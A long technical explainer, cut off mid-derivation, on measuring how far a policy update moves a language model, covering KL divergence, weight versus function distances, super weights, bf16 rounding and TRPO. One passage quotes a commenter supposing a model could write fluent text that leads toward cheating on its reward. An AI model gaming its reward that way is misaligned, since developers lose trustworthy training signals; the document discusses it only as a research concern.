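# Measuring how far a policy update moves a model: output-based and information-based alternatives to KL divergence

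## What a policy update changes and where the change can be measured

In reinforcement learning, a computer program produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chatbot developers use this method late in training, when the model can already write fluently and has many abilities they want it to keep. They therefore often add a regulariser, a rule that limits how far training may move the model, which requires a way to measure that movement. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. There are others, and which changes count as large depends on the measure used.

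### Weights, policy and reward

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The network therefore determines how likely each possible reply to a prompt is, and researchers call this mapping from prompts to reply probabilities the policy.

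The weights determine the policy but are distinct from it, because one could in principle write the policy as a table listing the probability of each reply to each prompt, without mentioning the weights.

The reward is the number that a reply earns. It can come from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict human ratings, or from a program that checks whether, say, a sum is right. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes how an update proceeds: the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights according to

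$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a (a token or a whole reply) in situation s. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. Ψ is a score for how good the action was, usually compared with an average. If two replies to the same prompt get rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, so Ψ is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The update makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely. The slightly changed policy then generates new replies, and a training run often repeats this process for thousands or millions of batches.

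The update can change more than those two replies, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. An update that improves arithmetic can also alter the tone of a reply or the advice on an unrelated subject. Lambert writes that when training goes too far, the symptoms include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

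### KL divergence and its two directions

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of each output's probability under P divided by its probability under the other distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

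Suppose an assistant can answer a certain question only "yes" or "no". It answers "no" 1% of the time before training and 50% of the time after. KL divergence averaged over the new policy's answers is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.614. Averaged over the old policy's answers, it is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.637. The first figure is about two and a half times the second, although both measure the same change. They differ because the "no" answers, whose probability grew fiftyfold, have a weight of 0.5 in the first average and only 0.01 in the second.

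Language-model training normally uses reverse KL, the version that averages over the new policy's own outputs. It is large when the new policy starts doing things that the old one hardly ever did. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) counts this as a safety property because the KL penalty is high once a very rare action stops being rare, even if ordinary numerical differences between the two sets of probabilities remain small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that reverse KL becomes infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an output that had zero probability under the old one, so the penalty rules that output out entirely.

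Forward KL, which averages over the old policy's outputs, is large when the new policy rarely or never produces something the old one often did. If the old policy answered "yes" and "no" equally often and the new one always answers "yes", the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is only ln 2, about 0.69. A reverse KL penalty therefore does comparatively little to stop a policy from dropping outputs it used to produce.

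People often speak of "KL distance", and Lambert uses the phrase while noting that it is colloquial. A metric, or distance in the mathematical sense, must be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B. KL has neither property. The yes-or-no example has already shown the asymmetry. A third policy that answers "no" 10% of the time shows how the triangle inequality fails. The reverse KL is 0.144 for the move from 1% to 10% and 0.511 for the move from 10% to 50%, but 1.614 for the whole move. A developer who added up the two steps would get 0.655 and underestimate the total by more than half. A divergence is zero only when two distributions are identical, but it need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality.

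### Four levels of change

A policy update changes a model's weights, but a KL limit does not limit the distance between the old and new weights. P and Q are probabilities of outputs, and the weights θ do not appear in the definition of KL divergence. In practice, according to Lambert, the training software samples a reply from the model in training, computes the reply's log-probability under both that model and a frozen earlier copy, and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction would still work if the two networks had different numbers of weights, as long as they shared a vocabulary.

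The LessWrong question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* describes the history of these algorithms as a gradual shift from measuring changes in parameters to measuring changes in outputs. Its earliest example is the natural policy gradient of 2001, which sized its steps by the change in action probabilities rather than the change in parameters. KL divergence already compares outputs instead of weights, so the open question for output-based alternatives is which property of the outputs to compare.

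Suppose someone asks an assistant how often to take a painkiller, and the assistant has three possible replies. Two different training runs change its policy in two different ways:

| Reply | Before training | After run X | After run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Take one tablet every six hours." | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: "One tablet, four times a day." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| C: "Take one tablet every two hours." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

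Run X changed the wording but not the advice, while Run Y changed only one word, which tripled the dose.

Each run changed billions of *weights*, but the table doesn't show which run changed them more. The reverse KL, computed from the *output probabilities*, is 0.85 × ln 18, or about 2.46, for both runs, because the only difference between them is that B and C are swapped. Any other measure that uses only the probabilities and treats all outputs alike will also give both runs the same value.

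The runs differ at the level of *meaning*, where X is close to no change and Y is a large one. A count of shared words would rank Y as the smaller change, because C resembles A far more than B does. The fourth level is *outcomes*, here the number of tablets the person swallows. Outcomes usually follow meaning, but not always. A hurried reader might take "one tablet, four times a day" for four tablets, so run X could cause harm even though the assistant's advice did not change. Run Y could also turn out to be harmless, if a pharmacist catches the error in reply C.

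The LessWrong question argues that people really want an update to leave outcomes undisturbed. One commenter thinks the KL penalty keeps a model from drifting into gibberish but does little to restrain its long-term plans, so the model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to cheating on the reward. The commenter offers no experiment to support this intuition, but the painkiller table shows how it could be true.

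Choosing where to measure the change is awkward because the levels closest to people's concerns are also the hardest to measure. Weights can be read from a file, and the network outputs probabilities each time it runs. Measuring a change in meaning requires a judge of which sentences agree, and measuring a change in outcomes requires either waiting or a model of the world.

### Limiting one step and limiting total drift

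Developers ask a regulariser to do two jobs, often with the same formula.

Limiting how far a single update moves the model keeps the estimate of the update's gain in reward reliable. The estimate uses scored replies from the sampling policy, the version of the model that generated the current batch. Once the weights change, those replies are no longer a fair sample of what the model would produce, so the algorithm weights each reply by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This correction works only for small changes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) proves that the true gain in expected reward is at least the estimated gain minus an error term. This term grows with the square of the largest shift in token probabilities at any point in a reply, and roughly with the square of the reply's length. The trust region is the set of policies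 close enough to the sampling policy for the estimate to be reliable.

The policy being trained can differ from the one that generated the data even before the first update. Developers generate replies with one program and train with another, and Qi and colleagues show that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out another source of difference in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. Developers commonly split one large batch over several updates, so by the later updates the model has already changed from the policy that generated the data.

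*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates this first job in an experiment with models trained from scratch, which had no earlier model worth staying near. The reverse KL penalty instead compared each model with the snapshot that had generated the data. Without this penalty, training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each reply against others for the same prompt, collapsed on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and errors rose as training went on.

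The second job is to measure how far the model moves over the whole run from a reference policy, a fixed earlier model that is usually the one that entered reinforcement learning. One purpose is to keep the model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, since *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the reward model is reliable only on such text. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty for moving away from the reference a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the flaw. Another purpose is to preserve old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned policies, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks.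 Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for this relation. His formula for the divergence averages over the original policy's outputs, whereas the usual training penalty averages over those of the policy being trained.

Many systems compare the new policy with both the sampling policy and the reference policy. The version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for language models does so in separate parts of the algorithm, using a penalty to discourage departure from the reference. The same text calls this penalty "the trust region", which can be confusing because the improvement guarantee that gave trust regions their name concerns the sampling policy.

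Keeping each update small does not guarantee that the total drift stays small. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) bounds total drift by adding up bounds on the individual updates. KL is not a true metric, so the paper first converts each update's KL into a bound on one, equal to the square root of half the KL. If each update may have a KL of up to 0.01, the bound is about 0.07 per update, on a metric whose maximum is 1. A training run has thousands of updates, but the total exceeds 1 after fifteen and no longer limits the drift.

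Researchers disagree about whether the second job still needs doing. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that the recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no penalty towards a reference model. In his own group's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group left it out of the final recipe. He reports that in long tasks of twenty or more turns, the failure that mattered was drift from the sampling policy. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), also on long tasks, keeps a KL penalty to the base model alongside a limit on each step. It explains the disagreement by saying that recipes without the penalty have plenty of fresh tasks, whereas repeated training on the same tasks narrows the range of what a model does. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the need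 for a reference penalty depends on the supply of fresh tasks.

A measure may suit limiting a single step but not limiting total drift, or the reverse. Between the sampling policy and its immediate successor, KL's asymmetry hardly matters: for a shift from 50% to 51% in the yes-or-no example, both directions give 0.0002. After a long run, the two directions can differ severalfold, and the choice between them determines whether lost habits or new ones are penalized more. Moving from reply A to reply B doesn't change the advice about the painkiller, so there is little reason to penalize it when limiting total drift. There is a reason to limit it in a single step, because only about five of a hundred replies sampled from the old policy were B, and the algorithm's estimates for a policy that mostly answers B depend on those five.

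## Why distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between outputs

The most direct way to limit an update would be to limit the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Computing this distance takes no prompts, replies or probabilities, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. A large change in the weights can leave every output the same, and a very small one can change the outputs a great deal.

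### Equal steps with unequal effects

A network with two weights is enough to show both problems. It takes a number x and computes

$$y = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$$

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With both weights at 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 3. Now change the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The input of 3 becomes 30 and then 3 again, and the same cancellation happens for every other input. The weights have moved a distance of about 9 and the function is exactly what it was.

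The network computes the same function with weights (100, 0.01) as with weights (1, 1). Adding 0.01 to the second weight doubles the output for every positive input in the first case, but raises it by only 1% in the second.

Policies behave in the same way. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The table shows the effect of lowering θ by 2 from two starting points. KL divergences are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

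| Change in θ | Probability of "yes" | KL averaged over the old policy's answers | KL averaged over the new policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −2 | 0.500 to 0.119 | 0.434 | 0.328 |
| 8 to 6 | 0.9997 to 0.9975 | 0.0015 | 0.0028 |

The weight moves equally far in both rows, but the KL is about 300 times larger in the first row when averaged over the old policy's answers, and more than 100 times larger when averaged over the new policy's. In the second row, "no" becomes about seven times as common, which can matter for some purposes, but only two answers in a thousand change.

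### Sensitivity, depth and symmetry

The effect of a small step depends on the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. For the ReLU network with an input of 1, the entry for the first weight is w₂ and the entry for the second is w₁. Both are 1 at the point (1, 1), but at (100, 0.01) they are 0.01 and 100, which is why a small addition to the second weight has a large effect. For the sigmoid policy, the only entry is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0 and about 0.0003 at θ = 8.

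The change in output also depends on the direction in which the weights move. Starting from (1, 1), raising both weights by 0.01 increases the output by about 2%. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.01 changes it by only 0.01%, because the two effects almost cancel. The Euclidean distance between the old and new weights is the same in both cases.

Depth adds a further complication, because each layer of a network works on the output of the one before. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start with a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. Let r_a be the size of the change in a as a fraction of a, and r_b the same for b. The output then changes, as a fraction of its old value, by at most

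$$(1+r_a)(1+r_b)-1$$

For a network with L layers, the bound they prove has the same form:

$$C^{L}\,\big[(1+r_1)(1+r_2)\cdots(1+r_L)-1\big],\qquad C=\frac{\beta\kappa^2}{\alpha}$$

Here r_k is the overall size of the change in layer k's weight matrix, divided by the size of the matrix. The constants α and β are the smallest and largest fractions of a signal that the network's nonlinear step lets through, and κ is an upper limit on how unevenly the weight matrices stretch different inputs. In the ideal case, the factor in front of the square bracket equals 1. A 1% change in every layer can then change the output by up to 2% in a two-layer network and up to 17% in a sixteen-layer one. If every layer changes by 10%, the limits are 21% and about 360%.

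They assume that the network's gradient changes according to the same product, with the front factor set to 1, and call this assumption "deep relative trust". They present it as a model rather than a theorem, partly because ReLU blocks negative signals entirely, which violates a condition of the proof. They tested it on a two-layer and a sixteen-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits. At ten points in training they froze the network, moved every layer along its gradient by a chosen fraction of the layer's size, and recorded the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) and the change in the gradient. Both grew almost exponentially with the size of the move in the sixteen-layer network and much more mildly in the two-layer one.

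Measuring changes relative to the size of each layer removes one of the two problems in the ReLU example. Adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.01 is a relative change of 100%, and the bound correctly allows the output to double. The move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is still a problem, because the bound allows an output change of 1,800% when the true change is zero.

Some changes to a network's weights, called symmetries, leave its function exactly as it was. One is to multiply all the weights leading into a ReLU unit by any positive number and divide all the weights leading out of it by the same number. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged because the next layer's sum doesn't depend on the order of the units. The number of possible orders for a layer of 400 units has 869 digits. Each order is generally a different point in the space of weights,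 but they all give the same function.

Symmetries probably matter less for one small update than for comparing networks that have moved far apart. Plain gradient descent does not move the weights along a symmetry, because the gradient has no component in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses, scales the step for each weight separately, so it can move the weights along such directions.

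### Comparing the functions directly

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, proposed skipping the weights and comparing what two networks do with the same inputs. Their function-space distance is

$$\|f-g\|\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(x_i)-g(x_i)\right|^2}$$

where f(x_i) and g(x_i) are the two networks' outputs for input x_i. Suppose a classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 on one picture and stay the same on another. The squared difference is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for the first picture and zero for the second. The average is 0.09, and its square root gives a distance of 0.3.

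The distance between two models' outputs can be estimated from a practical number of inputs, even though a function has a value for every possible input. In image-recognition experiments, a few hundred examples were generally enough for an estimate within a few percent, though the distance between successive epochs (full passes through the training data) needed nearly a thousand.

They then trained the same network three times on 5,000 pictures, from different random starting weights. The three sets of weights began far apart and moved further apart during training. In function space, all three runs started at nearly the same point and followed almost the same path early in training, then separated later. All three ended up fitting the training pictures perfectly and classifying about half of the unseen pictures correctly. Someone who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the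 runs had little in common.

The ratio of function distance to weight distance also changed within a single run. It was highest early in training, then fell, and levelled off around epoch 60, at about the time the test error stopped improving. The network's weights and function were both still changing at that point. For most of training, the function moved less in epochs when the weights moved further. When both distances were measured from the starting point, they had a clear positive relation, although its slope also changed during training. Removing batch normalisation and weight decay altered the trends, but the ratio still varied considerably.

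A fixed limit on weight change would therefore have allowed more change in behaviour at some stages than at others. The networks were small image classifiers trained from scratch, so this particular pattern may not carry over to reinforcement learning on a language model, which starts from a network that has already had long training.

### Two penalties on function change

Benjamin and colleagues used their distance in two ways, which correspond to limiting total drift and limiting a single step.

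To limit drift, they stored 1,024 examples from earlier tasks, along with the network's outputs for them when it finished learning each task. While the network learned a new task, they ran the stored examples through it again and added a penalty proportional to the distance between its current outputs and the stored ones. They tested this on eight versions of the handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, which the network learned one after another.

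With Adam and no protection, the network had almost completely forgotten the first task by the end. The function penalty preserved accuracy on that task better than retraining on the same 1,024 examples did, possibly because retraining overfits to such a small set. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to each weight according to its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the outputs depend on that weight. It did worse than synaptic intelligence (SI), which penalizes changes to each weight according to how much that weight contributed to earlier learning. The comparison may favor the function penalty, since the researchers tuned its strength but used the published settings for EWC and SI.

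Hilbert-constrained gradient descent adjusts each training step to reduce how far it moves the network's outputs. The optimiser first computes an ordinary update, then measures how far that update would move the outputs on a separate batch of inputs, and corrects it accordingly. With one such correction, each update takes five passes through the network instead of two.

On an image-classification task, the rule did better than plain gradient descent early in training, but not in the final stage when both used the same learning rate. With a learning rate three times higher, its final test accuracy was slightly better than plain gradient descent's. On a task where the network received the pixels of a digit one at a time, the rule did better than plain gradient descent but worse than Adam. Adding the correction to Adam improved Adam's results too. This is reasonable evidence that limiting function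 change can help, at least in networks that process sequences. None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning.

### Which inputs to average over

A function-space distance is an average over inputs that someone has to choose. Benjamin and colleagues average over examples from the data the network learns from, and point out that this differs from averaging over all possible inputs.

The difference can be as large as one likes. Add a second unit to the ReLU network, so that it computes

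$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$$

The new unit affects the output only when x is greater than 5. If every input in the sample is below 5, the measured distance between the outputs of the networks with v = 0 and v = 1,000 is zero.

Rare inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns overdoses, a random batch of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A few hundred examples may be enough to estimate the average change but far too few to find an unusual prompt on which the model's answer has reversed.

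For language models, the distance between outputs also depends on which model writes the replies, because the network's input at each step is the prompt plus the reply so far. Averaging over replies from either the old or the new model leaves out situations that only the other model reaches. Choosing between them is the same as choosing between the two directions of KL, and neither option covers prompts that are missing from the training set.

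A cache of old examples works well when the developer can list the tasks worth protecting, but nobody can do that for a general assistant. *RL's Razor* found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting of other tasks, so the available prompts might be able to substitute for the missing ones. That finding is a correlation from particular experiments, though, and the overdose prompt could still be an exception.

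### Single weights that matter and large changes that do not

In large language models, some weights can affect the output far more than others. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models, setting between one and six of these "super weights" to zero in each. In Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, zeroing one lowered its score on four-option science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

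They also zeroed the two largest weights of a certain type in each of five other models, which made no measurable difference. They had picked these weights by size alone, so the five models may have super weights elsewhere, but the result does show that size is a poor way to find the weights that matter. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the unaffected models, were around 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which collapsed when it lost two super weights. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, report that across several families of models, a small subset of weights has a very large influence on performance and the great majority have hardly any.

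The number of weights that change is also a poor guide to how far the outputs move. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super-weight positions in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once.

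### How little the weights move in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning normally changes weights by tiny amounts, and it seems at first to leave most of them alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had little effect on the fraction of weights left unchanged.

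Much of this stability comes from rounding. Language models usually run in bf16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same from one training step to the next, even though about 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up until they are large enough to alter the rounded weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes an update that can change nearly every weight at full precision but only about 1% of them after rounding.

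In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for changed weights in a way that accounts for the number format and found a wider range, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They did find a real pattern, in that different training runs from the same base model tend to change weights in the same regions. But the overlap disappeared when they rotated the weights in a way that preserved the model's function, so even this pattern depends on how the network is parameterized.

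Training a small number of values can also have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Each number feeds into many weight matrices through fixed random patterns, so far more than 13 weights change. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In their other main experiment, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on the same problems, and the trained one reaches 91.8%. The gain on harder problems is more convincing. The average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training adjusts every weight. Llama models responded less to such small updates. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change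 its style, for example by writing longer answers.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, compared the precise copy of a model with the rounded copy that generates its replies. Rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.4%. In one run on programming problems, the rounded copy solved 59.8% and the precise copy 9.1%. The gap reached at least 12 percentage points at some stage in five of the nine runs they checked.

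Gao and Gao then switched to random rounding, which rounds each weight up or down with a probability that depends on how close it is to each of the two nearest allowed values, and computed the training updates on the rounded copy. Random rounding can move a weight up to twice as far as ordinary rounding, yet the two copies now stayed within 3 points of each other in all twelve runs. Gao and Gao explain that ordinary rounding holds back the same weights in the same direction for 50 to 150 steps, so the errors add up, whereas random errors tend to cancel. The direction of a weight change apparently mattered more than its size. The models had at most four billion weights and many configurations had only one run, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

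Another of their experiments shows that a small change in weights can have a large effect on outputs. A single update at a learning rate of one millionth raised the precise copy's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the rounded copy was still at 19% after three updates. An Adam step at that rate moves each weight by roughly a millionth, which in a model with 1.7 billion weights adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.04. Zeroing the two largest weights in the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B moves the model by more than 1, at least 25 times as far, but had no measurable effect. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tests.

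### The case for limiting weights anyway

A penalty on weight change takes little compute. It needs a stored copy of the old weights but no prompts, sampled replies or extra run of the network, and nobody has to choose which inputs to average over. The bound that Bernstein and colleagues prove holds for every non-zero input, including those no developer thought to test, whereas a distance estimated from a sample gives no such guarantee.

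This guarantee can be extremely weak. If the weight matrices stretch some inputs ten times as much as others, κ is 10, and the bound for a sixteen-layer network is multiplied by at least 10³². To make the bound useful, the limit on weight changes would have to be so strict that the model could learn almost nothing.

Training always puts some limit on weight change. Bernstein and colleagues explain that an ordinary gradient step minimizes a linear estimate of the loss plus a penalty on the squared distance the weights move. A lower learning rate means a stronger penalty and so a tighter limit. Restricting the form of the change can also help. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-rank updates, which confine the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, reduced forgetting.

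The success of SI in the digit experiment suggests that the problem is more with treating all weights alike than with weight penalties in general. However, weighted penalties need data from the old task to estimate how much each weight matters, and memory to store the estimates. For a small network with two layers of 400 units, Benjamin and colleagues calculate that EWC stores over a million extra numbers, equal to the number of pixels in 1,465 of the digit images. The estimates also go out of date as the weights change. EWC measures each weight's importance at the end of the old task, but in the sigmoid policy the sensitivity at θ = 0 is about 750 times the sensitivity at θ = 8. A penalty based on the sensitivity at θ = 8 would hardly resist a move back towards zero, even as each further step changed the outputs more.

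## How the KL penalty works and why it became the default

A distance between two sets of weights is more useful if it scales each direction of movement by how much that direction changes the outputs, and if the training software recalculates those sensitivities at every update. KL divergence provides such a distance for single steps. For total drift, it is attractive for a different reason, because a short formula gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

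### A distance on weights that comes from outputs

Suppose an update changes the weights from θ to θ + δ. The KL divergence averaged over the old policy's outputs is the average of log π_θ(y) − log π_{θ+δ}(y). When δ is small, a Taylor expansion of the second logarithm gives

$$\log \pi_{\theta+\delta}(y) \;\approx\; \log \pi_\theta(y) + \delta^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) + \tfrac12\,\delta^{T}\,\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\delta$$

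The first term cancels against the old log-probability. The second averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so any rise in one output's probability comes with an equal fall elsewhere. Only the curvature term survives, and the same argument about sums lets one rewrite it with first derivatives:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\delta^{T} F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)^{T}\right]$$

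F is the Fisher information matrix, with a row and a column for every weight. Both directions of KL give the same F, so the asymmetry hardly matters for small steps.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) writes this matrix as JᵀMJ, where J is the Jacobian described earlier and M describes how fast the KL grows as the outputs change. The distance on weights therefore comes entirely from the outputs. If a network's weights move along a symmetry, such as the rescaling in the ReLU example, the outputs stay the same and this distance is zero.

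An ordinary gradient step maximizes the gain in estimated reward for a given Euclidean distance in parameter space. The natural gradient maximizes it for a given KL instead, which changes the step direction from the gradient g to F⁻¹g. The resulting step moves further along directions that barely affect the outputs and less far along those that affect them strongly.

For the sigmoid policy, which answers "yes" with probability p, the Fisher information F is the single number p(1 − p). A KL budget of 0.01 permits a step of up to √(0.02/F).

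| Starting point | Permitted step | True KL if θ falls by that much | True KL if θ rises by that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.28 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| θ = 8 | 7.7 | 0.56 | 0.002 |

At θ = 0 the approximation is almost exact. At θ = 8 the downward step takes the probability of "yes" from 0.9997 to 0.57, and the KL divergence is 56 times the budget. This happens because F measures how sensitive the outputs are to θ only at the starting point, and they become far more sensitive as θ falls toward 0.

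Schulman and colleagues proposed an algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), that checks for this kind of error. It uses F to choose the direction of a step and a first guess at its length. It then computes the actual KL and the estimated gain, and shortens the step until the KL is within the limit and the estimated gain is positive. In the sigmoid example, halving the step once brings the KL down to 0.014, and halving it again brings it to 0.001. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

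The Fisher matrix is also too big to write out in full for most networks. One network in the TRPO experiments had only 33,500 weights, but its matrix would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids writing out the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the matrix's products with a few vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Ten products were enough, and they could be calculated from a tenth of the data.

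### The improvement bound

TRPO also came with a theorem about how much a policy can change before the estimate of its improvement becomes unreliable. Let η be the policy's expected total reward, with each later step's reward discounted by a further factor of γ. The training algorithm cannot compute η for a new policy without running it. It can compute an estimate, L, which scores the new policy's actions in the situations that the old policy visited. Schulman and colleagues proved that

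$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\,\varepsilon\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here α is the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities in the situation where they differ most. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, which equals the probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The term ε is the largest advantage, the most any action can be better or worse than the policy's average in the same situation. An earlier bound by Kakade and Langford covered only new policies that were mixtures of the old policy and another, while this one covers any stochastic policy.

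The error grows with the square of α because the estimate L goes wrong only when the two policies disagree more than once. If both policies run with the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action except with probability α, L correctly accounts for their first disagreement. It doesn't correctly account for a second one, which happens in a situation that the old policy might not have reached. Two disagreements have a probability of roughly α².

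The constant in front of α² is very large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a total variation of 1% gives an error term of 3.96, while the largest estimated gain at that distance is 2. The theorem can then guarantee an improvement only if the total variation stays below about half a percentage point in every situation. Schulman and colleagues also say that the penalty the theory recommends would make the steps very small.

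KL enters through Pinsker's inequality, which states that

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

so a limit on KL is also a limit on total variation. (TRPO's own derivation uses a looser version without the ½.) For a KL of 0.01, the limit is the 0.07 used in the first section to add up drift. The sigmoid policy comes very close to that limit when it starts from θ = 0. If it starts from θ = 8 and moves down until the true KL is 0.01, the total variation is only 0.011, so the KL budget is much stricter there than the theorem requires. What the algorithm gets in return is a smooth function. Total variation has a kink at zero change, because of the absolute values, and so has no Fisher matrix to guide the step.

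The working version of TRPO departs from the theorem in two ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL, because Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a penalty strength that worked reliably. It also limits the average KL over the situations the old policy visited instead of the maximum, since nobody can check every situation. Limiting the average gives weaker protection, because a situation that makes up one visit in 10,000 could have a KL of nearly 100 while the average stayed at 0.01.

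They used a budget of 0.01 in all their experiments. On simulated robots, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient with a fixed penalty strength, even after they tuned it, did well on the two easier problems but never learned to hop or walk forwards. They could test the maximum-KL version only on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned a little more slowly. On seven Atari games, TRPO beat the earlier methods on only some. The experiments support limiting the change in outputs at each step, but they compared KL with other ways of choosing the step and not with other measures of output change. (PPO later replaced the KL budget with a simpler rule that clips probability ratios.)

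### The best policy under a KL penalty

When developers limit total drift from a reference policy, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy should then maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

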